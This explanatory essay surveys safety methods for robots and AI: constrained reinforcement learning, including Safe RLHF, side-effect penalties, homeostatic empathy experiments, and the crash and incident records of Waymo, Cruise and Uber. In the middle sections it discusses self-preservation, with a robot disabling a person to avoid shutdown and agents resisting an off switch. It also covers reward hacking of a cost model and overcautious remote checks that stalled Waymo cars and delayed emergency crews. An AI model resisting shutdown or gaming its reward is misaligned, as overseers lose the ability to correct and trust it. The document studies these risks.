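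Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who created the SafeLIBERO tests, point out in *VLSA* that traditional geometric safety filters treat every object as the same kind of static obstacle. Their filter uses a vision-language model to identify the most critical obstacle in view. It then encloses that obstacle and the robot's gripper in imaginary ellipsoids and changes any movement that would make the ellipsoids overlap. Such a filter could put a person first if someone configured it to. As they describe it, their mathematical guarantee covers the gripper and one obstacle, if the model has identified and located that obstacle correctly. The obstacles in their tests were objects such as milk cartons.

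### The same mathematics for harmful answers

Constrained reinforcement learning has protected people from harmful text as well as from collisions. In 2023 Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University introduced Safe RLHF, which applies the Lagrangian method to language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback asks people which of two answers they prefer, which is hard to say when the more helpful answer explains how to make a weapon. Dai and colleagues instead asked separately which answer was more helpful and which was more harmful. The helpfulness judgements trained a reward model and the harmfulness judgements trained a cost model. The language model then learned to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost under a limit.

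Three rounds of this training reduced the share of harmful answers to the researchers' test questions from about 53 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, and people also rated the answers more helpful. The method thus transferred well from robots in simulated obstacle courses to chatbots. But the researchers could not take the cost function from robotics, so they had to define categories of harm and pay people to judge thousands of answers.

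Limiting only the average is a weakness here too. The cost model scores safe answers below zero and harmful ones above zero. If nine harmless answers score −1 each and one answer with instructions for making a poison scores 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. The cost model can also misjudge an answer, and the language model may learn to exploit the mistake.

By 2025 the method was being applied to robots again. Three of the researchers behind Safe RLHF, including Dai, also worked on SafeVLA, and Zhang and colleagues say that Safe RLHF inspired its training procedure. The skill clearly transferred, but in the opposite direction from the original argument, since a method for protecting people from harmful text helped a robot avoid getting stuck in corners. Zhang and colleagues also argue that safety mechanisms for language models cannot be applied directly to robots, because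 physical dangers are so different, and they had to build new scenes and write new costs.

In 2026, the SafeDojo team drew inspiration from a constrained version of group relative policy optimisation. The standard technique, which language-model developers use widely, has the model make several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The SafeDojo team scores reward and cost separately within each group before weighing cost against reward.

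### Penalising harm that nobody listed

All of these methods need a list of harms. Researchers who study side effects try to do without one by discouraging any large change that the task doesn't require. One prominent method is attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes up the method and assumes that the designer may have specified the reward wrongly.

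The designer gives the agent several extra goals, which it does not pursue. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each of them after taking that action, and how well it could achieve them after a baseline action such as waiting. The penalty adds up the differences:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, wait)|

Here *Q*ᵢ is the most the agent could expect to achieve on extra goal *i*. To make the penalty comparable between situations, the designer can divide it by the total the agent could achieve after waiting.

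Suppose a cleaning robot has two extra goals, reaching the door and putting a vase on the table, which are worth 5 and 8 if it waits. If it drives straight ahead and breaks the vase, the door becomes worth 6 and the vase 0, so the penalty is 1 + 8 = 9. If it drives around the vase, the door is worth 5.5 and the vase still 8, so the penalty is 0.5. The robot avoids breaking the vase because that would prevent it from doing something it could otherwise have done, so nobody had to specify that breaking vases is bad.

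The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, which matters for the coffee robot in Russell's example. Suppose a person is about to switch the robot off. If the robot waits, it will probably be unable to achieve anything, but if it attacks the person to prevent this, it keeps all its abilities. A rule that penalised only losses would allow the attack and in effect train the robot to protect itself. Penalising gains as well gives the attack a large penalty, because it leaves the robot far more capable than waiting would have.

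Turner and colleagues also tested the method in SafeLife, a game whose levels contain patterns that a careless player easily destroys. A single randomly generated extra goal was enough to prevent many side effects while the agent still completed its task. This suggests that a designer need not foresee each kind of damage, although a grid game is much simpler than a home or a street.

The method's main weakness for protecting other people is that it measures what the agent could do, which an injury to somebody else may not affect. If the cleaning robot bruises a visitor's ankle, it can still reach the door and move the vase as easily as before, so the penalty is zero. Adding a goal that depends on the visitor would help, but the designer would have to think of the visitor. The method may also penalise useful changes, and an agent can always reduce the penalty to zero by waiting.

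Penalties of any kind can lead an agent to do nothing. *RLVP* (July 2026) examines penalties for specific bad actions that a computer can check, such as running a destructive command. It advises against penalising an agent for failing to make progress, since the agent can avoid unproductive steps most easily by taking no steps at all. Penalties for bad actions alone did not reliably produce agents that were both well behaved and successful, so the researchers also had to reward the agent for meeting its obligations and begin training with a few scripted examples of good behaviour. Their approach does not address unlisted harms, because it uses only penalties that can be verified.

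*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from May, puts the affected person's outcome directly into the formula:

utility = outcome − *β* × harm rate

The harm rate compares an action with a reference action, and *β* sets how much weight harm receives. One of the paper's examples is surgery for early-stage disease, which may cause complications that a less invasive treatment would have avoided. Suppose that surgery scores 3 points better on average but leaves 20 per cent of patients worse off than the gentler treatment would. With a *β* of 20, the penalty is 4 points, so the gentler treatment becomes the better choice. This protects people whose harm an average would hide, but it requires data on what happens to them. A hospital can follow up its patients, but the delivery robot's owner may never learn what happened to the bystander.

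## Agents trained to keep themselves in good condition

Limits and penalties protect only the people a designer thought to include. A machine that cared about people's wellbeing might also protect those the designer overlooked, and a few scientists think a machine could come to care about others by first having to look after itself. This idea is more ambitious than engineers learning from the safeguards they build, because the machine itself would apply what it learned about its own safety to people.

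The intuition comes from living things. A child who has burned a hand knows why someone else flinches from a stove, and so is probably more careful with others. Most machines have no such experience because their owners charge, cool and repair them.

### Robots with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argue that intelligent machines should have self-preservation as a "meta-goal". They model this on homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, chemistry and other internal states within the range it needs to survive. They suggest building the machines from soft materials with embedded sensors, so that a machine could be cut and would detect the damage. They predict that such machines would have equivalents of feelings, work better across a range of environments,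 and help scientists study consciousness.

Those predictions don't cover the safety of other people, but the paper does discuss it, according to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*. Man and Damasio doubt that a robot with feelings would be dangerous, provided it could also "know about the feelings of others". Elsewhere they expect ethical and sociable behaviour to come from an "obligatory link" between the robot's feelings and other people's. That is a stronger condition, because a robot could know what others feel without its own feelings being linked to theirs, as a torturer does.

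Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Man and Damasio, later took the proposal further, writing in *Science Robotics* that artificially vulnerable, fully empathic AI is necessary to protect human welfare. Crable, writing for Damasio's university in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, reports that Damasio has since received a patent for his idea. The machine would monitor variables that represent its health, which good actions would stabilize and undesired actions would disrupt. Somebody would still have to decide which actions are undesired, much as the designers of a constrained robot have to choose what its constraints limit.

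In *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots* (2019), Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, predicts that a robot given a nervous system for pain would develop an equivalent of the mirror neuron system, brain circuits that respond both when an animal does something and when it watches another do the same. Through this system the robot may feel the pain it sees in others, and it would gradually develop empathy and compassion. A primitive morality would then emerge, and the robot could become a moral agent to which people owe moral treatment in return.

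Asada's experiment covers only the start of this sequence. He and his colleagues built a soft touch sensor whose signal distinguishes a rubbing finger from a hammer blow. He calls the generation of moral behaviour "now a story of fantasy", and his list of unsolved problems includes getting a robot to act to relieve someone else's pain. Yue (2022), in *The Making of Imago Hominis*, objects that Asada has no empirical evidence that a robot with such a nervous system would feel pain or become aware of anyone else's. Asada does cite a brain-imaging study in which the emotional parts of the brain's pain network responded when people watched someone in pain, but the participants already loved the person they were watching.

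A robot can also have a form of pain without concern for others. In 2016 Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin, who had also worked on the crash tests at DLR, designed an artificial nervous system that makes a robot withdraw from damaging contact. They wanted to make it safer for people and robots to work together, and a robot that pulls back may release a hand it is pressing. Asada points out that they did not consider empathy. If the reflex responds only to damage to the robot, it may come too late to protect the hand, just as a force limit chosen to protect a gearbox may be too high for a person's chest.

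### A reward for staying near a set point

Man later tested part of his proposal with Naoto Yoshida of Kyoto University. They published their first simulations as Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, and extended them in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). Both papers use homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which an agent has an internal variable, such as energy, and a set point where that variable should be. A quantity called the drive, *D*, measures how far the agent is from the set point. The agent earns a reward for reducing it:

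reward = *β* × (*D* before − *D* after)

The constant *β* scales the reward. In one simulation, the set point is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, and *β* is 100. The agent loses 0.003 energy at every step, and a piece of food adds 0.1. If its energy is −0.2, eating raises it to −0.103 and earns a reward of about 2.9, while waiting earns about −0.1. If its energy is 0.1, eating takes it further from the set point and earns about −2.9. The agent therefore learns to eat when it is hungry and stop when it is full.

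This safeguard is purely self-protective, because the formula contains nothing about anyone else. Yoshida and Man wanted to know what it would take for such an agent to help another.

### Whether to feed a partner

The first simulation imitates experiments by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh with a monkey that had none. One agent, the Possessor, has food. At each step it either eats or passes food to the other agent, the Partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

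Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor.

| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in its own | Learned to feed the Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Yes, often more than necessary |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly when the Partner was low |

In the affective and full conditions, the Possessor's drive is

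*D* = *D*(Possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(Partner)

Yoshida and Man call this homeostatic coupling, and it changes the Possessor's behaviour. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Eating guarantees high energy at the next step, while passing food leaves the Possessor with a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low, which raises its drive by about 0.29 on average. Without coupling, the Possessor gains nothing by taking that risk, so eating is always best. With coupling, feeding a Partner whose energy is low reduces the combined drive by about 1.47, much more than the risk adds. If both agents are low, the Possessor does better to eat first, because its own recovery counts twice as much.

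Across 20 training runs for each condition, only coupled Possessors kept both agents going for long periods, in runs of at most 2,000 steps. Without coupling, the Possessor let the Partner starve, even though this also ended the Possessor's own run. An agent close to its set point has little further reward to earn, so it loses little if the run ends early.

In the second simulation the Partner cannot leave the left end of a row of five squares, and the food is at the right end. To help, the Possessor must pick up food, carry it along the row and hand it over. Each piece lasts an agent about 33 steps, and the Possessor needs only about 12 of those steps to feed them both. It had plenty of time to help with little effect on its own condition, but again it learned to help only with coupling.

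In the third simulation, both agents roam an open field and collect food. An agent whose energy falls too low cannot move until the other feeds it, and accidents occasionally leave a healthy agent in the same state. Yoshida and Man observed a coupled agent fetch food for its immobile partner and revive it. Agents without coupling did not learn to help, although either of them might need rescuing later.

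That last result may partly reflect short-sighted training. An accident struck each agent only about once in 2,000 steps, while a reward 300 steps ahead counted for about 5 per cent of its full value. A more far-sighted agent might learn to keep its partner alive as insurance. It would probably stop helping once the partner was no longer useful. Bostrom fears the same of an AI that no longer needs to cooperate.

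### Is coupling just a reward for helping?

A sceptic could say that the Possessor helps because Yoshida and Man rewarded it for helping. Under their formula, it receives half as much reward for improving the Partner's condition as for improving its own by the same amount. The designers chose whose condition would count and how much, as designers do when they add a penalty for hitting bystanders.

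Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, argues that coupling an agent's internal state to its partner's distress can work differently from giving it a bonus for helping. He built a simple agent by hand, without training, that chose actions only by their predicted effect on its own internal state. The partner's distress entered that state before the agent planned. In a one-step test, the agent passed its food to the partner only when the partner's distress counted at least 0.91 times as much as its own. When it passed the food, it ended with 0.54 units of energy instead of 0.79, and the partner ended with 0.44 instead of 0.19.

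In a longer test, the agent had to carry food along a corridor. It always helped its partner with coupling, but never when it could only see the partner's state. It also stopped helping when Sanyal disconnected the coupling or fed it false information about the partner. The failure to help without coupling is weak evidence on its own, because Sanyal's design gave the partner's state no other way to affect the agent's choices. Yoshida and Man's agents could have learned to use what they saw, but their reward gave them no reason to.

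Sanyal also found that the effect of coupling depends on the agents' circumstances. In the corridor, a coupling strength of 0.25 was enough for a rescue when energy needs were low. When the agents used energy faster and gained less from food, no strength he tried led to a rescue in the time available. An agent whose coupling was tuned in easy conditions could stop helping in an emergency.

Coupling still has one advantage over a list of harms. The agent in the open field responds to its partner's low energy whatever the cause, so nobody has to foresee each kind of accident. But it responds only to energy, so it would have no reason to avoid breaking its partner's leg unless the injury affected the partner's energy. The coupling also would not protect a third agent outside it.

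### Reading another body by comparison with its own

In the experiments so far, the simulator gave the agent its partner's exact energy level. A robot in a home would have to judge a person's condition from outward signs. Yoshida and Man therefore gave both agents a fixed network that turns their energy level into a display of five numbers, a crude equivalent of a facial expression.

The Possessor uses its own energy and display to train a second network, the self-decoder, to estimate energy from the display. It then applies the self-decoder to the Partner's display and uses the estimate in place of the Partner's true energy. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived in the row of squares, with 95 per cent confidence intervals from 20 runs.

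| What the Possessor has | Trained self-decoder | Untrained self-decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the Partner's display | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| An estimate of the Partner's energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling and sight of the display | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupling and an estimate of the energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats runs out of energy after 333 steps. The Possessors without coupling therefore did about as well as if they had given no help, even when they could estimate the Partner's hunger. With coupling and a trained self-decoder, the pair survived six to eight times as long.

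Training the self-decoder more than doubled survival when the Possessor had both coupling and information about the Partner. By learning about its own body, the agent gained a skill that helped it look after another, much as the original argument predicts for engineers. But learning this skill did not give it a motive to help. An agent that knew its partner's state still let it starve, which counts against the weaker of Man and Damasio's two conditions. Their "obligatory link" did produce helping, but the designers had to build it in.

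In the second simulation, coupling helped even when the self-decoder was untrained and its estimates were essentially arbitrary. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and did not see it in the first simulation. The result remains unexplained, but they suspect it has to do with energy being a continuous quantity in the second simulation.

The method also assumes that both agents express the same state in the same way. Yoshida and Man compare this to animals of one species, but a robot and a person are much less alike. Suppose a robot sits still when its battery is full and moves around when it needs to charge. If it judged people by its own behavior, it might conclude that someone lying unconscious was in good condition. Engineers could train it on human signs of distress, but then it would be learning from data about people rather than from its own experience. Even when the agents are identical,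 one that looks after itself well will seldom come close to starving, so it may have few examples of the signs that matter most.

A coupled agent that relies on an estimate of its partner's condition benefits whenever the partner seems to recover, so a more capable one might also learn to change the signs of distress without treating the cause. For example, a household robot could shut the bedroom door so that it no longer hears a child crying. Yoshida and Man's agents could not do anything similar because their worlds contain only two agents, one need and a few actions, and food is the only remedy.

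### A reason to stay switched on

A drive to stay in working order could also make a machine harder to control. This worry usually arises even if nobody builds in such a drive, because an agent can achieve most goals more easily if it continues to exist. Russell's coffee-fetching robot, for example, disables the person who might switch it off so that it can still fetch the coffee.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks this argument needs more support than it usually gets. An agent may have several goals, one of which might be to respect what people want. Self-preservation could then serve one goal while damaging another, so nobody can predict the agent's behaviour without knowing how it weighs its goals. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would set back many goals, which gives an agent some reason to accept a shutdown that prevents one.

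These objections are less reassuring about the robots that Man and Damasio propose, because designers would deliberately build self-preservation into them, so nobody has to infer it from their other goals. Thorstad also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their off switch. Under assumptions that include indifference to tampering with the switch, an agent will try to prevent the press whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on to what it expects if it is turned off. Someone building a homeostatic robot therefore needs to know how it values being off.

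Yoshida and Man's agents had no off switch, but their reward formula suggests how they might respond to one. If later rewards count as much as early ones, the intermediate drive values cancel out, and an agent's total reward is *β* times the difference between its first and last drive. If switching the agent off simply ends the run, an agent at its set point has nothing more to gain and no reason to resist. An agent with an energy level of −0.5 could still earn 25 points by eating until it returned to zero, so it would miss those points if it were switched off before the meal. If the designers instead treat being off as a failure of the body, like running out of energy, every shutdown brings a large penalty. Man and Damasio's meta-goal of self-preservation seems closer to this second design.

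Coupling may not solve the problem and could make it worse. In the row of squares, the Partner starves if the Possessor stops working, so a coupled Possessor has another reason to stay on. Coupling also makes the Possessor respond to the Partner's energy, not its wishes. A person who wanted to switch off a robot built this way would influence it only if leaving it on lowered the person's energy.

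*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of models available up to mid-2025 and found that evidence of language models trying to preserve themselves was limited and came from narrow experiments.

Some researchers would remove the drive altogether. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes that a safe superintelligence must have no stake in its own continuation, and describes an attempt to train language models towards that attitude. According to its subtitle, this is a necessary condition for alignment, whereas Christov-Moore and colleagues consider artificial vulnerability necessary. The two claims conflict if vulnerability includes a wish to keep running.

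A robot can, however, protect its body without a general drive to survive. The falling humanoids learned from penalties for damage, with no reward for staying switched on. Developers who want a durable machine can use such penalties alone. If they add a drive to survive, they may also have to train the machine to accept shutdown, and Thorstad argues that existing methods for doing so greatly reduce performance.

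## Self-driving cars

A collision usually damages both cars and can injure the people in either, so a car that avoids collisions protects strangers as well as its own passengers. The claim that useful safeguards also protect others should therefore hold better on roads than in a factory or a refinery, and driverless cars have now covered enough miles to test it. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

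### Waymo's crash record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving on the same types of road in the same places. Waymo's own researchers wrote the study, which was peer-reviewed. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers (margin of error 87 to 99 per cent). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 types of crash.

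Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They read the description of each reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent. The reduction in all reportable crashes ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher.

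In September 2026, Waymo (2026) published its own analysis of a much longer distance, 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June. It found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The table shows the main crash types.

| Injury crashes over 271 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
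| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With another vehicle, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars still have. A cautious car could cause some of these by braking suddenly. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum article by a former senior adviser to the US highway safety agency, put the rate of rear-end collisions for self-driving cars at about twice that for human drivers. But a newer study by Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often.

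To calculate these reductions, Waymo counts the injury crashes it has to report under a federal order and divides by the miles its cars have driven, which gives 0.67 per million miles. The human rate comes from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which brings it to 3.77 per million miles. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would fall to about 74 per cent.

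Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so other researchers can check its results. Choosing which human drivers to compare is a harder problem. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers in cars of every age, and a sober driver in a new car would set a higher standard. The insurer Swiss Re partly addressed this in a study of claims over 25 million Waymo miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92 per cent lower than for human drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for people driving recent models. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

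The crash reports also have weaknesses because the operators write them. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify operators' accounts of their crashes. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Teoh and colleagues also had to rely on these accounts.

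Jang found that 52 per cent of the driverless crashes happened with nobody in the car, which makes them look milder because there was no one inside to injure. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars and 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with someone inside, the 28 per cent rose to 44, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set one off are also down by 82 per cent. An empty car can also injure a pedestrian as badly as an occupied one.

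### Pedestrians barely dent the car

The pedestrian figures matter most for the claim about safeguards, because a collision harms the pedestrian far more than the car or its passengers. Suppose a 2,000-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 25 miles per hour and the two briefly move together. The pedestrian goes from a standstill to 24 miles per hour, while the car slows by less than 1. The passengers feel a bump, and the car may need a new headlight.

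Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians are down by almost as much as its crashes at intersections. Engineers who wanted only to protect the car and its passengers would have had far more reason to avoid trucks and walls than people on foot. Some of the drop in pedestrian crashes comes from shared protection, since the sensors that find a truck can also find a pedestrian, and the same brakes stop for both. But the software also has to recognise people on foot and predict where they will walk, which does very little to protect the car. Like the German research arm, Waymo's taxis had to be safe around people from the start, so they are weak evidence of transferred skill.

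### Pulling over with a person underneath

A driverless car also needs a procedure for what to do after a crash, or when its software can't find a way to continue. Engineers usually want it to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International, the engineering society that defines the levels of driving automation, uses this term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't finish its trip. Stopping in the lane can qualify, but other traffic may hit the car there, so pulling over is often better for the passengers and other drivers.

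On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 miles per hour.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and lost track of the woman. A side camera still showed her legs, and the software briefly detected them but never identified them as part of a person. The car therefore tried to clear the lane, as its designers intended after a minor side impact, and dragged her. It stopped for good only when a check on its own condition found one wheel turning at a different speed from the others, which the software mistook for a fault in the car.

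SAE's definition refers to the risk of a crash, and a car that creeps towards the kerb with someone trapped underneath may be at no risk of crashing. A human driver who had just hit something would normally get out and look. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay still after a collision like this one.

Stopping can also be more dangerous than carrying on, as it is for a humanoid robot that falls when someone cuts its power. IEEE Spectrum describes a Cruise taxi that began a left turn in June 2022, then braked in the middle of the intersection because it predicted that an oncoming car was about to turn. The other car was going too fast to turn and hit the taxi, injuring people in both cars.

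### One second before the brakes

Cruise's engineers had not foreseen an unusual accident. Uber's engineers, by contrast, had thought about emergency braking and deliberately held it back.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the causes in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 100 metres away. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would move into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

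The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for this situation, which the NTSB report calls "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The car sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact and hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

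A car travelling at 43 miles per hour covers about 23 metres in 1.2 seconds. Braking hard over that distance could have cut the impact speed to roughly 15 miles per hour if the brakes had taken full effect at once, though it would not have stopped the car. Uber's rule gave no value to that reduction, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a collision at 15 miles per hour than at 39.

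Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. Sudden braking for no apparent reason can cause a rear-end crash, and by May 2022 the US highway safety agency had received 758 complaints about it from drivers of two Tesla models, according to IEEE Spectrum. But Uber relied on an operator who received no alert during the delay, whereas a nuclear plant that bypasses an automatic shutdown still alerts its operators immediately. The NTSB identified the probable cause of the crash as the Uber operator looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators.

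The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever the self-driving software was in control. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, the braking system prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber had disabled a working safeguard for pedestrians without adequately replacing it.

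### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

Waymo's cars have also harmed other people's interests by being too cautious. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that it introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" in the early days of its service. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that the requests piled up.

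Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, hardly anyone has to wait. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, and after an hour a car at the back waits 15 minutes. A check that works when one car needs help can therefore fail when a whole fleet needs help for the same reason. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars in March 2026.

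The city's transport agency described the effects of Waymo cars stalling during the blackout to state regulators in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96 per cent of cases, the cars eventually drove on by themselves. But a disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the phone to Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledged that it was hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout itself.

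A self-driving car that waits at an intersection where the traffic lights are out is unlikely to be damaged. Any passengers lose some time, but the delay may do much more harm to someone waiting for an ambulance stuck behind the car. Waymo's crash record doesn't include these delays, because it covers only crashes that involve contact with one of its cars. The comparison with human drivers would also omit a collision between two other vehicles trying to get around a stalled Waymo.

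Some of the robotaxis even blocked one another, so safeguards that work for each car don't necessarily work for the street as a whole. A commentary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggests that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent, because some cars have to move before others can.

Even before the blackout, dispatchers had trouble getting help from Waymo. During an emergency in June 2025, according to SFMTA, they called the company's hotline five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. Since the blackout, Waymo has given its cars more information about power cuts and made it easier to add staff during a major incident. At a city hearing in March 2026, officials asked Waymo to connect its software directly to the city's warnings to avoid an emergency area,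 but KQED reports that the company's representative would not commit to this. A state law passed in 2024 required operators, starting in July 2026, to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds.

City officials and Waymo agreed at the hearing that the company relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars, according to a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA). The public pays for this work when firefighters move a stalled taxi for the company.

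The latest restrictions concern freeways, which Waymo's comparison with human drivers does not cover. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

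Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt at the construction site and that its cars had not hit anything. It then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order applied only to California. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to Waymo's freeway service in the state in 2026. A car can drive past a row of cones undamaged and still endanger the road workers behind them, who depend on every driver staying out. The DMV did not have to wait for a worker to be injured before acting.

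### Did safety pay?

If the deployment gate works, unsafe companies should lose their customers or their permission to operate. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies and find that commercial success has been closely tied to safety. Waymo, which expanded cautiously and published more about its safety, became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics often accuse of using its customers as testers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, though it was still unclear when the essay was written how much these would hurt the company.

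Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these results. Four companies are too few to establish this, especially since they differed in other ways. For example, Google's wealthy parent company has supported Waymo. When General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. Uber sold its unit in 2020, more than two years after the crash in Tempe.

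Safety clearly contributed to Cruise's decline, but mainly because Cruise lost its permits. The DMV suspended them three weeks after the dragging and accused Cruise of withholding video of it. Cruise could then no longer carry passengers without a driver in San Francisco, regardless of demand. Narayanan and Kapoor say Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. This is in some tension with their judgement that regulation played a "small but helpful role". Regulators did relatively little from day to day, but the threat of losing a permit gave every company a reason to be careful.

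Passengers would have found it hard to exert the same pressure. At the rates in Waymo's comparison, someone who rides 1,000 miles a year would be in an injury crash about once in 265 years with human drivers and once in 1,500 years with Waymo. Nobody can notice that difference from personal experience, so passengers have to rely on published figures. The crash reports exist because the government requires them, but companies don't have to report their mileage, and IIHS says that only Waymo volunteers it. A passenger looking for the safest robotaxi therefore couldn't compare Waymo's crash rate with a competitor's.

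Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to third parties, but they are slow. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about 243 million dollars over a crash more than six years earlier, in which a car using its Autopilot driver-assistance system killed a woman standing at the roadside and seriously injured her boyfriend. Recalls are faster, as Cruise's software change showed, but that recall came only after someone had been hurt.

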